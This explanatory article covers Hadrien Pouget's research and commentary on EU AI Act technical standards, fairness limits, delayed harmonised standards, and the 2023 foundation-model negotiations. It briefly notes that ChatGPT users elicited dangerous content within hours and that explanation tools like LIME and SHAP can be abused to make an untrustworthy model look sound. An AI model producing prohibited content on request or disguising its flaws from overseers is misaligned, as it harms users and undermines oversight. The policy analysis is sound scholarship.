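# Hadrien Pouget on EU AI standards and the regulation of foundation models

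## Who Hadrien Pouget is and how EU product law uses standards

Hadrien Pouget is a computer scientist turned policy researcher who writes about how governments regulate artificial intelligence. His best-known work concerns the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023 and which came into force in August 2024. The act sets broad safety duties and leaves the detail to technical standards, documents that specify what a company should measure, test or record. In January 2023, Pouget (2023) pointed out that nobody had written those standards and doubted that anybody could, in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2023) called the essay "terrific" the same month in *More Skeptical About Standards*.

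Pouget came to the subject through software testing. He took his degrees in computer science at Oxford and worked there as a research assistant, publishing several papers on how to test machine-learning systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment's biographical page, *Hadrien Pouget*. One of them, *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021), presents a way to test image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Testing a classifier on new pictures requires knowing the right label for each. Testers usually take a picture with a known label and alter its pixels so slightly that the label cannot have changed, but this only catches faults that tiny changes reveal. The Oxford group instead used a generative network to make new pictures of a chosen object, then adjusted the network's inner layers to change the shape, colour or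 background until the classifier got the answer wrong.

To check the method, the group planted a fault in each of eight classifiers. One learned to tell palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear. The group then generated 200 tests per classifier. About 70 percent of the palace and castle tests exposed the fault, and the share ranged from 9 to 94 percent across all eight classifiers. The group put the share for existing methods at zero. They judged by eye whether a test showed the fault, which they concede was partly subjective.

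An earlier paper that Pouget co-wrote, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), is more relevant to regulation. It compared ordinary classifiers with ones hardened against pixel changes. When the changes were coarse, such as a different shape for a building, the hardened classifiers failed at about a third of the disturbance that the ordinary ones withstood. A system can therefore do better on one test of robustness and worse on another, which is awkward for a law that simply requires robustness.

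Pouget was first author of a third paper, *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020), on agents that learn by trial and error. It adapted a debugging method that treats a line of code as suspicious if it runs often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. The team replaced some of an agent's choices with a default, such as repeating its last action, and used the record of which runs failed to rank the decisions by importance. The agents often performed about as well, or only slightly worse, when they used the default in 90 percent of situations.

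After Oxford, Pouget took a master's degree in technology policy at Cambridge and then joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Lawfare's author page, *Hadrien Pouget*, lists him as a visiting research analyst there. He later became an associate fellow, and Carnegie now lists him as a former one. His explainer *Institutional Context*, which he has revised since it was first published, lists his later post as AI policy expert at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

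His main publications between December 2022 and November 2024 include:

- 16 December 2022: *Standard Setting*, an explainer on how the EU gets its standards written. Koen Holtman and Tekla Emborg updated it in 2025, so parts of it are now theirs.
- 20 December 2022: *Institutional Context*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute on the EU law behind the AI Act.
- 12 January 2023: the Lawfare essay on missing standards.
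- 5 April 2023: *What Will the Role of Standards Be in AI Governance?*, a post for the Ada Lovelace Institute on why debates about AI regulation centre on standards.
- 3 May 2023: *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI*, with Matt O'Shaughnessy, on the patchwork of American AI policy.
- 3 October 2023: *A Letter to the EU's Future AI Office*, with Johann Laux, advice to the office that would help carry out the act.
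- 5 March 2024: *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, with Ranj Zuhdi, a comparison of AI standards with those of older industries.
- July 2024: *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary on the summit that France was to host.
- 27 August 2024: *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper with 24 authors that he led with Claire Dennis of the Centre for the Governance of AI.
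- 5 November 2024: *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post for OECD.AI that starts from the history of the UN's climate panel.

One article, which Pouget wrote with O'Shaughnessy, covers the United States and makes a useful contrast with the others. They wrote it for readers who saw no US equivalent of the AI Act and concluded that the US government had done nothing. In their account, Congress had funded research and the government's own use of AI, but had largely avoided rules for private companies. It ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write an AI Risk Management Framework, which the institute stresses is voluntary. The White House set priorities through documents such as the October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which carries a disclaimer that it is not official policy. Binding action was left to federal agencies,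 which could only reinterpret their existing powers. Some did so energetically, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was working out how equal-opportunity law applies to hiring software. Others had little reason to hurry, and the White House budget office was more than a year late with guidance that Congress had ordered in 2020.

Pouget and O'Shaughnessy also thought the Trump and Biden administrations were closer on AI than their language suggested, since Biden had neither enforced nor repealed Trump's AI orders. They did not expect a comprehensive US statute soon. An American seller of hiring software in 2023 therefore had to work out how laws written for human employers applied to its program. The EU was preparing a single statute that would give the same seller a fixed procedure.

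### From legal duty to CE mark

Most of that procedure is older than the AI Act. It comes from the New Legislative Framework, a template for product law that the EU adopted in 2008 and also uses for products such as toys and medical devices. Pouget warns that newcomers cannot properly understand the act without knowing this framework, because they will mistake routine EU practice for something new. The law professor Margot Kaminski (2026), explaining the act to American lawyers, likewise traces its core to product safety law, but adds that the provisions on general-purpose AI, which were drafted late, depart from that model. Kaminski examines the consequences of treating AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. A CV-screening program sold by a small company is a fair test of that choice, because it is plainly both.

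The company begins with the essential requirements, the broad legal duties that a product must meet before it may go on sale in the EU. Legislators deliberately make these only specific enough to be legally binding. The AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are those used in areas that the act lists as sensitive. ActuIA, a French AI news outlet, names recruitment as one of these areas. The requirements cover documentation, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among other things. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that the data must have "appropriate statistical properties" and people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", but that the act does not define either phrase further. The company therefore has to decide for itself whether, for example, a recruiter who is shown a ranking and has half a minute for each applicant is overseeing the software effectively.

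It does so through a risk management system, which the act also requires. In older industries, manufacturers routinely list the hazards, grade each by severity and likelihood, and work on those whose combined grade is unacceptable. Grading is fairly easy when the harm is a cut finger. But the main hazard of a CV tool is discrimination, and Pouget and Zuhdi found that existing risk standards tell companies to set a limit for acceptable risk without giving meaningful guidance on how. They suggested that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could supply some. For systems that evaluate people for jobs, it might decide that a consistent 20 percent gap in scores between protected groups calls for further investigation. The figure is their illustration and has no legal force.

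CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies independent of the EU, write these instructions. The Commission sends them a request that lists the parts of the law to cover and sets a deadline. They can refuse, but Pouget, Holtman and Emborg note that they usually accept even when they doubt they can deliver in time. For the AI Act, the Commission adopted its request in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the law.

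A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Its experts come from the national standards bodies, whose members include companies, public authorities and civil society groups, which typically pay a fee to join. The experts are not paid by CEN and CENELEC, and they may not reveal working drafts. A code of conduct obliges them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even when this conflicts with their employers' wishes. Critics doubt that this is enough, and complain that the process is closed and that large technology companies have the resources to dominate it.

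Once the experts agree on a complete draft, the national bodies comment on it. Their comments often conflict, and the experts can look for a compromise, reject some of the comments or delete the disputed passage. If they delete it, the standard may no longer cover everything the Commission asked for. For example, if the drafters cannot agree how large a gap between men's and women's scores is tolerable for the CV tool, they might require companies to measure the gap but set no limit on it. The national bodies then vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result, usually for sale.

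A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission first assesses whether the standard satisfies the request and matches the act. For the AI Act, it decided to do this assessment itself, though in January 2023 Pouget had expected consultants from Ernst & Young to do it. Once cited, the standard is a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and courts will assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers, but only those. If the CV company follows a harmonised standard on data and none exists on human oversight, it still has to show by other means that it meets the oversight requirements.

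Before the tool goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a documented check against all the relevant requirements. Depending on the law and the product, the maker, a public authority or a notified body (an outside assessor accredited by a member state) carries out the check. Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers of recruitment tools assess their own tools, so no outsider has to examine the CV tool at this stage. The company keeps the paperwork, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. It may then sell the tool in every member state.

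Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products already on sale, have the final say. They can demand the company's documentation, its datasets and, under certain conditions, its source code. If rejected applicants complain and the authority finds that the tool marks down older women, it can take the product off the market, whatever the company concluded in its own assessment. It can also remove a product that a notified body wrongly approved, or one that meets every requirement but still proves too dangerous. The company is also liable for damage that a defective product causes, and Pouget notes that a breach of EU rules makes it easier to sue.

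### Why a voluntary standard carries weight

Harmonised standards are voluntary. The CV company could read the act with a lawyer or use a guide from an industry association, and Pouget and colleagues grant that such advice may arrive earlier or fit the product better. But it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't follow the standard must usually persuade an official that its own solution protects people at least as well, so it has to study the standard anyway. Most companies, especially small ones, are therefore better off following the standard. Pouget and Zuhdi point to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose unclear duties and compliance costs fell disproportionately on small and medium-sized firms.

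Where a statute only demands "appropriate" data, the people who write the standard decide much of what the law requires in practice. Parliament and the member states voted on the word "appropriate", but unpaid experts in a closed committee define it, and the Commission's final check is the main public control over what they write. Kaminski calls the act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around softer technical standards, and sees a threat to both its substance and its legitimacy.

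Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can bypass the committee by adopting common specifications, which are technical rules that the EU institutions write themselves. If it adopts none, the notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must interpret the act's requirements case by case, which Pouget expected to be slow, expensive and inconsistent. For example, a CV tool might pass inspection in one country and fail in another. This risk is practical because the act leaves this interpretation to standards that, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, "do not yet exist".

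## Writing standards that an AI system can be tested against

When Pouget published his Lawfare essay in January 2023, work on the standards had barely started. He argued that nobody knew what to write in a standard for the most capable AI systems, and that more time in committee might not change this.

### Why the essay doubted the tests

Under EU product law, a harmonised standard must give companies an "objectively verifiable" way of meeting the legal requirements. Pouget argued that the European drafters would therefore have to name the tests that a system must pass and the metrics for scoring it. The US risk framework does not have to go further than having companies plan and document their responses to the most significant risks.

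Pouget thought that no adequate tests existed for neural networks, the technique behind most recent advances in AI. A network may pick up patterns in its data that its makers never considered. An image classifier, for example, may rely on the background of a picture instead of the object, or on pixel patterns too faint for people to see. Researchers discovered the reliance on faint pixels only when somebody thought to check for it. ChatGPT's users got it to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, although OpenAI had tried to prevent this. Testers can only check for failures they have thought of, and Pouget considered it nearly impossible to anticipate most failures. In his own experiments at Oxford, at least one fault escaped most of the tests, even though the group had planted each fault and knew what to look for.

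Lawmakers can fall back on letting a person supervise and overrule the system. But the supervisor needs to understand why the system reached its answer, and Pouget thought the tools for this were unreliable too. Two well-known ones, LIME and SHAP, only try to explain individual decisions, and a 2020 study showed that people could abuse them to make an untrustworthy model look sound. He quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that "most of today's explainable A.I. is nonsense".

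If both premises hold, the drafters must either rely on tests and explanation tools that they know to be flawed or set requirements so strict that many neural networks fail. Pouget made an exception for narrow, low-risk uses, where he thought imperfect tools and an application-specific standard might be enough. This exception doesn't help the drafters much, since the Commission had asked them for standards on high-risk systems. Pouget also valued rules on monitoring and record-keeping, but warned that they could create false confidence.

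He saw three ways this could end:

1. The standards bodies write weak standards, and dangerous systems reach the market. Pouget thought this might be the likeliest result if the EU left the work entirely to them, given the industry interests involved.
2. The standards are too vague to help, or nobody finishes them. Assessors and national authorities then have to decide case by case.
3. The EU accepts that some systems cannot meet its requirements and keeps them off the market. Pouget was willing to defend this, even if it meant using simpler and less powerful AI until researchers understood neural networks better.

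The essay moves quickly from the premise that every set of tests has holes to the conclusion that no standard can give enough confidence. Medicine is an obvious counterexample, because regulators approve drugs even though doctors cannot predict exactly how a drug will affect a given patient. Pouget raised this comparison himself two months later, in an interview in Welch and Schneider (2023), *TikTok Live Show + AI's Regulatory Future*. He answered that medicine doesn't depend on written standards alone. A regulator looks closely at each drug, and when something goes wrong, expert witnesses can tell a court whether the doctor took a reasonable risk. A bad standard would make matters worse, because a doctor could prescribe a drug where it made no sense and then cite the standard as a defence.

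The EU has no equivalent of a drug regulator for CV-screening software. The vendor assesses its own tool, and if it follows a harmonised standard, the presumption of conformity gives the vendor much the same defence as the doctor has in Pouget's example. His argument is therefore stronger against the EU's procedure than against approving neural networks at all. In the interview, he also described a possible good result that the essay had left out, in which standards record what people know about testing and make clear when there is too little information for a decision.

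Joanna Bryson, who had praised the essay, did not dispute its technical claims. She was more worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to bind it. She still thought that "probably something good will come out" of the European process, partly because she admired Sebastian Hallensleben, who was leading it, but her confidence in the people involved doesn't settle which tests to use.

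### How to grade a harm that injures nobody

In March 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi asked what good standards look like in industries that already have them. Zuhdi is a consultant on software quality and regulation with a background in medical technology.

Manufacturers in those industries define their grades of severity and likelihood in advance. In the article's example, severity runs from "negligible" (no injury, or temporary discomfort) through "moderate" (a minor injury that needs treatment) to "significant" (serious injury, permanent impairment or death). Likelihood runs from "unlikely" to "very likely". The manufacturer plots each hazard on a grid of severity against likelihood, and a written policy states which squares are acceptable. The manufacturer must reduce any risk that falls outside those squares. If some of that risk remains, it must show that it used state-of-the-art measures and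 that the product's benefits outweigh the danger.

The AI Act protects fundamental rights, but there is no agreed scale for how serious a violation of them is. If a CV tool wrongly rejects a woman because of her age, the harm is negligible on a scale of physical injury, even though her rights may have been violated. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights. Courts usually judge how serious a violation is and whether some benefit justifies it, and their answers vary between member states.

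Pouget and Zuhdi found that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC did not want to set limits for risks to rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, and the campaign group European Digital Rights also wanted such decisions kept within "the remit of the democratic process".

Reducing the risks is also difficult. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, assigns one of four safety levels according to how dangerous a failure would be, and a table lists what engineers must do at each level. This suits ordinary software, which engineers can break into small parts and check separately. But Pouget and Zuhdi compare machine-learning systems to the human body, because nobody designed their internal workings by hand and people have to judge them by intensive testing. The software part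 of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI where safety is critical, a position close to Pouget's third outcome.

Standards written specifically for AI were less demanding. The Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed eight promising ones and rated them all middling or poor on maturity and detail. One of the better examples, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines five measurable levels but doesn't link them to risk, so a company cannot tell which level its product needs.

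For contrast, Pouget and Zuhdi point to the common specifications that the Commission adopted for medical tests that diagnose HIV or Covid-19. These set the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, which metrics to record and what score is good enough. They illustrate what "objectively verifiable" can mean, but the approach is hard to copy. An assessor can count an HIV test's errors because a person either has HIV or does not, whereas there is no comparable answer to whether an applicant deserved an interview.

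The HIV rules also suggest that the essay's exception is too restrictive. An HIV test is narrow but not low-risk. The same is true of many of the 240 AI-based medical devices that received a CE mark in Europe between 2015 and March 2020, when the field had no standards for AI. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, regulators could judge these devices because most had a narrow use and well-defined data. A narrow task with a checkable answer therefore seems to matter more than low risk.

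### What a 20 percent gap would measure

Since the standards bodies would not set limits for risks to rights, Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the Commission to consider setting them in guidelines or common specifications. The Commission could define levels of severity for different rights and work with civil society groups on what is acceptable. They offered their 20 percent trigger for investigating job-evaluation scores as one illustration, and thought the limit for access to medical services might be much lower.

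A number like this means little until somebody decides what it measures. In an invented example, a CV tool gives men an average score of 60 and women an average of 54. The gap is 10 percent of the men's average, so nobody has to investigate. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 71, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 21 points, about 30 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women get an interview. The women's rate is 30 percent lower than the men's, which puts the same tool well over the limit. A regulator who subtracts one rate from the other gets 9 percentage points, which is under the limit again.

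The employer can also affect the result without changing the software. If it raises the cut-off to 90 in the same invented example, 7.7 percent of the men and 4.3 percent of the women get through, so the women's rate is more than 40 percent lower than the men's. The vendor has to assess its tool before selling it, when it may not know which cut-off its customers will choose.

Pouget and Zuhdi wrote of a disparity "in scores", which suggests comparing averages, although applicants presumably care more about who gets the interview. They did not discuss which measure to use, but a standard can specify one. Just Security describes federal guidelines from 1978 that specified how American employers should measure pass rates by group in hiring tests, what gap counted as a problem, and what kind of study could show that a test predicted job performance. The guidelines, which the agencies wrote for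 pencil-and-paper tests, do not fit machine-learning tools well.

Some critics think that a standard should not contain such a limit. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because a violation depends on context and a judge has to decide whether one occurred. In their view, a threshold for unfairness amounts to a permitted level of discrimination, and a company could use it to claim that its product is "fair enough". Choosing the metric is also a moral decision, because many measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Gornet and Maxwell cite COMPAS, American software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, which penalised African Americans by one measure and treated them fairly by another.

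Gornet and Maxwell also doubt that the public could rely on a CE mark. Some breast implants and glucose monitors that carried the mark turned out to be seriously defective, and people might mistake a mark on an AI system for proof that it respects their rights. They would have standards define the available metrics and a common way to measure them, and leave the verdict to regulators and judges.

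This is closer to Pouget and Zuhdi's position than it appears, since neither pair wants CEN and CENELEC to decide how much unfairness is acceptable. They disagree about whether the Commission should publish a number in advance. A limit that triggers an investigation is easier to defend than a pass mark because it doesn't declare a 19 percent gap lawful, although a company with that gap would certainly cite the limit in its defense. Waiting for a judge can also be harmful. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Just Security argues that with no published standard for an acceptable error rate, nothing outside the agency forced it to correct the system before the harm built up. A limit that triggered an investigation could have forced that correction, if someone had also chosen a sensible metric.

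### Late standards and a later law

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. To save time, the standards bodies then adopted a measure they called exceptional and temporary. If the national bodies approve a draft at the comment stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

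One harmonised standard now exists, EN 18286. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the act requires, meaning the procedures a company uses to govern, document and control its work on an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, so it now carries the presumption of conformity. The standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias are still in development, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

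ANEC helped write EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it welcomes the translation of legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified". Pouget's essay had assumed that the demand for verifiable rules would push the drafters towards testing the AI system itself. EN 18286 meets that demand more easily, by having inspectors check a company's procedures. A vendor could have excellent procedures and still sell a CV tool that marks down older women. Pouget considered this kind of standard valuable but feared people would trust it too much.

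The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the high-risk duties and cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the member states on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* gives its entry into force as 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

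The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. There is also a grace period. A vendor that lawfully sells a CV tool before the December date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

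Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She mainly objects that the act requires too much of high-risk systems, which is almost the reverse of Pouget's concern. But they would probably agree that moving a deadline does not make a requirement easier to meet.

The situation in December 2026 most resembles the second of Pouget's three outcomes, in which the standards are unfinished. He expected that assessors and national authorities would have to manage without them. The EU has avoided that so far by moving the deadline, an option he did not discuss. The first outcome is still possible. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight*, warned that even standards finished in time might not cover the act's duties fully or practically. Outsiders have trouble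 judging this because the working drafts are confidential. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The delay alone does not prove Pouget right about the technology. Pouget and colleagues point out in their explainer that standards bodies also ran late on medical devices and radio equipment. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes a committee of hundreds of experts from 35 countries arguing about working methods and about who could take part. Such a committee might well have missed its deadline even if everyone had known how to test a neural network.

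The contents of the remaining standards will provide better evidence. According to the 2025 update of the explainer, they will probably set few numerical limits and rely instead on expert judgement. Food-safety experts can set a maximum for lead because they have long experience with the products, but AI is too new and too varied for that. Reliance on expert judgement is hard to reconcile with rules that any inspector can verify.

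There is only indirect evidence on whether testing methods have improved enough since 2023 to weaken Pouget's argument. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, which fits Pouget and Zuhdi's advice to write separate standards for separate technologies. It also concerns a task where testers can often agree on the right answer. However, the July 2026 regulation still lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and poor robustness among the inherent risks of AI systems. The EU has yet to cite a standard under the act that sets a test for an AI system to pass.

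## Setting rules for general-purpose AI models over French objections

A general-purpose AI model such as GPT-4 has no fixed job, unlike a CV-screening tool, so it is less clear where a tester should begin. Pouget and Zuhdi discussed these models separately in their March 2024 article. The EU had already argued about them at length. In late 2023 France, with German and Italian support, resisted binding rules on the models so firmly that it endangered the whole AI Act.

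### Products without a fixed purpose

Manufacturers normally begin a risk assessment with a product's intended use and the misuse they can reasonably foresee. OpenAI trained GPT-4 only to predict the next word, yet people can use it for many tasks. Pouget and Zuhdi note that a system built to give medical advice would have to meet different requirements if somebody used it to run a job interview. Discussion of general-purpose models has therefore focused on generic risks, such as hate speech or the disclosure of personal data the models have memorised. Pouget and Zuhdi thought that without a concrete scenario, these worries would remain hard to turn into practices an inspector can verify.

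The training data for general-purpose models includes books, code, websites, images, audio and video, in quantities that are hard to scrutinise. A model may answer two similar questions very differently, and it may state falsehoods confidently. If a manufacturer builds a medical device on such a model, regulators know much less about the device's data and likely outputs than they did about the narrow devices they approved before.

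The act also expects developers to reduce risks with "state of the art" techniques. The Commission takes this to mean established and proven methods, not experimental research. But the safety policies that the UK collected from leading AI companies for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 showed no consensus on the right approach. Pouget and Zuhdi asked whether any method was yet both proven and adequate.

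The difficulty then passes to companies that build on other companies' models, as the vendor of the CV tool might. Existing safety standards assume that a developer controls the data, design and evaluation, but this vendor would control little of that. It could train the model further on its own examples, but Pouget and Zuhdi were unsure how far this would remove any bias the model already had.

Pouget and Zuhdi wanted standards bodies to state which existing standards apply to general-purpose models. Technical reports could do this faster than full standards, which usually take about three years to write. Model makers would have to give customers a standard set of facts about training data, possible biases and performance. Customers would also get guidance on evaluating a model before using it for anything sensitive. Pouget and Zuhdi advised the Commission to encourage CEN and CENELEC to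 work with the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, and the AI Alliance, which has a broader membership.

Their precedent for the guidance was IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software. A manufacturer that puts off-the-shelf software into a device must assess the software's safety from the supplier's documentation. If the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and testing. A CV vendor could do the same, most easily if it uses the model for one narrow task, but it could test only for the failures it had thought of.

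### How the negotiations broke down

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not specifically address general-purpose AI models. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's appearance in November 2022 took EU legislators by surprise. In June 2023 Parliament added obligations for what people then called foundation models. It still had to agree on a text with the member states in trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission.

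By October the negotiators were discussing a tiered system, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, promoted it. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google warned against overlapping layers of obligations and doubted that the proposed thresholds were good proxies for risk. The consumer organisation BEUC, by contrast, feared that only systems from very large companies would face adequate rules, according to the news service Agence Europe.

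The talks broke down around 10 November, after France, Germany and Italy had turned against the Spanish approach. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing an alternative. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, and any later sanctions would apply only to repeated breaches. The three governments argued that the risks lay in the applications of AI "rather than in the technology itself".

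Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already said on 15 November that leaving the matter to later implementing acts might end the deadlock, but that he did not want to delegate it. The two sides were closest on documentation. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, found that Parliament, Spain and the three governments all put transparency at the centre of their proposals. They disagreed about whether the law should require it, what should happen to a company that ignored it, and whether the most powerful models needed anything more.

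Two start-ups had lobbied hard for the lighter version. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, traces much of the French position to Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in April 2023 that had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, who argued that the act could kill the company. As a minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation, even if that made Europe's rules differ from America's. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company insisted in its lobbying papers that the law cover only applications, and the German government took up this argument.

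A list of meetings shows access but doesn't prove influence, because the governments may have held these views anyway. The best evidence of influence comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of another French AI company, Dust. After a dinner with President Macron, he wrote that the top of the French state had made an announcement based on something he had said a week earlier. European businesses were divided. According to Stanford CRFM, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Many such firms, like the CV vendor, would depend on what the model maker chooses to disclose.

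### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the clearest argument against regulating models in a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Mensch compared a model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and strengthen networks without regulating the language. He thought foundation models were more abstract tools of the same kind, and that nobody could regulate "an engine devoid of usage".

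The comparison with a programming language works well for deliberate misuse, where the wrongdoer chooses the harmful purpose. It is weaker for faults that a model acquires in training, because a programming language has no comparable faults to pass on. If a model has learned to rate women's CVs lower, every vendor that builds on it may inherit the fault, and none of them can inspect the data that caused it. A rule that covers only uses makes the vendor responsible for something that only the model maker can investigate.

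Stanford CRFM called it "myopic" to place all the burdens on the companies that build applications, partly because model makers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts. It also examined the complaint about cost. It wanted every developer to publish a set of facts, and it expected all but three to cost very little because developers already record them for their own purposes. The exceptions were the sources of the training data, a summary of that data, and the risks along with the steps taken against them. These estimates left out legal fees, which could be considerable for a company that has to disclose what it trained on. Stanford CRFM could not estimate the cost of its stricter tier, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model.

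### The December compromise and its threshold

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, that kept the two tiers, which Genna (2024) explains in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. Every provider of a general-purpose model must supply technical documentation to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the model, and must have a policy for complying with copyright law. Models under free and open licences get lighter duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Providers of any model that poses systemic risk must also evaluate it (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

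Some governments remained unhappy, and four member states could have been enough to block the text. But the member states' representatives approved it on 2 February 2024, and Parliament followed on 13 March.

The act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. A common estimate multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. An invented model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

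6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the threshold. If its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens instead, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the stricter duties apply by default.

The threshold is based on the number of training operations, which is only a rough guide to danger. A legal scholar writing for Verfassungsblog (2023) thought that only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two other models had exceeded it, while companies such as Mistral were learning to make smaller models more capable. The scholar also called the minimum rules for all models "a tiger too toothless". Stanford CRFM had proposed setting the tiers by impact, using measures such as how many people use a model or how many applications are built on it. This would cover a small but widely used model only after it had spread, whereas a developer can calculate training operations before release.

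The Commission can depart from the presumption in either direction, and Genna thinks this gives it too much freedom. The act describes the most dangerous capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which he considers nearly a tautology. In his view, the Commission could conduct industrial policy by choosing which models to designate.

### Pouget on Washington and Paris

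Pouget published little on the dispute itself, and the press does not appear to have quoted him about it. He set out his views mainly in two Carnegie commentaries, one from just before the breakdown and one from the following July.

The earlier piece, *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* (Pouget, 2023), discussed an executive order that President Biden had issued two days before. The order required developers of advanced AI to share information with the US government. Some EU member states worried that if only Europe regulated these models, their own start-ups would suffer and American companies would benefit. They also suspected that the leading American companies were calling for strict rules to keep competitors out. Pouget thought the order could ease these worries because it showed that the US government was willing to restrict its own industry, whereas the companies'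 earlier voluntary commitments had been "cold comfort".

He also thought the EU could borrow from the order's definitions and its list of information that companies must report. He suggested the act set up a legal structure and leave the details to later Commission acts. This was close to the delegation that Benifei did not want.

The reassurance had little visible effect. The talks broke down nine days after Pouget's commentary appeared, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pouget had pointed out the order's legal limits and called legislation from Congress "crucial", but he did not mention that a later president could revoke the order. His suggestion about later acts is more consistent with what followed, since the final law allows the Commission to adapt the criteria for systemic risk.

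In July 2024, Pouget wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France "almost sank" the AI Act when it tried to weaken the rules on powerful systems. He looked for France's reasons in a report by the French government's AI commission, which largely dismissed the risks of the most advanced models as hype. The commission suggested that others were using these risks to justify barriers to entry, which would concentrate AI development in already dominant, mostly American companies.

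The French commission even found this motive in Biden's order, which Pouget had offered as a reassurance to Europeans. One provision required American computing providers to report when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The commission's report called it an attempt to slow foreign AI development, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Pouget remarked that the commission was apparently unimpressed by the reporting duties the order also imposed on American AI companies.

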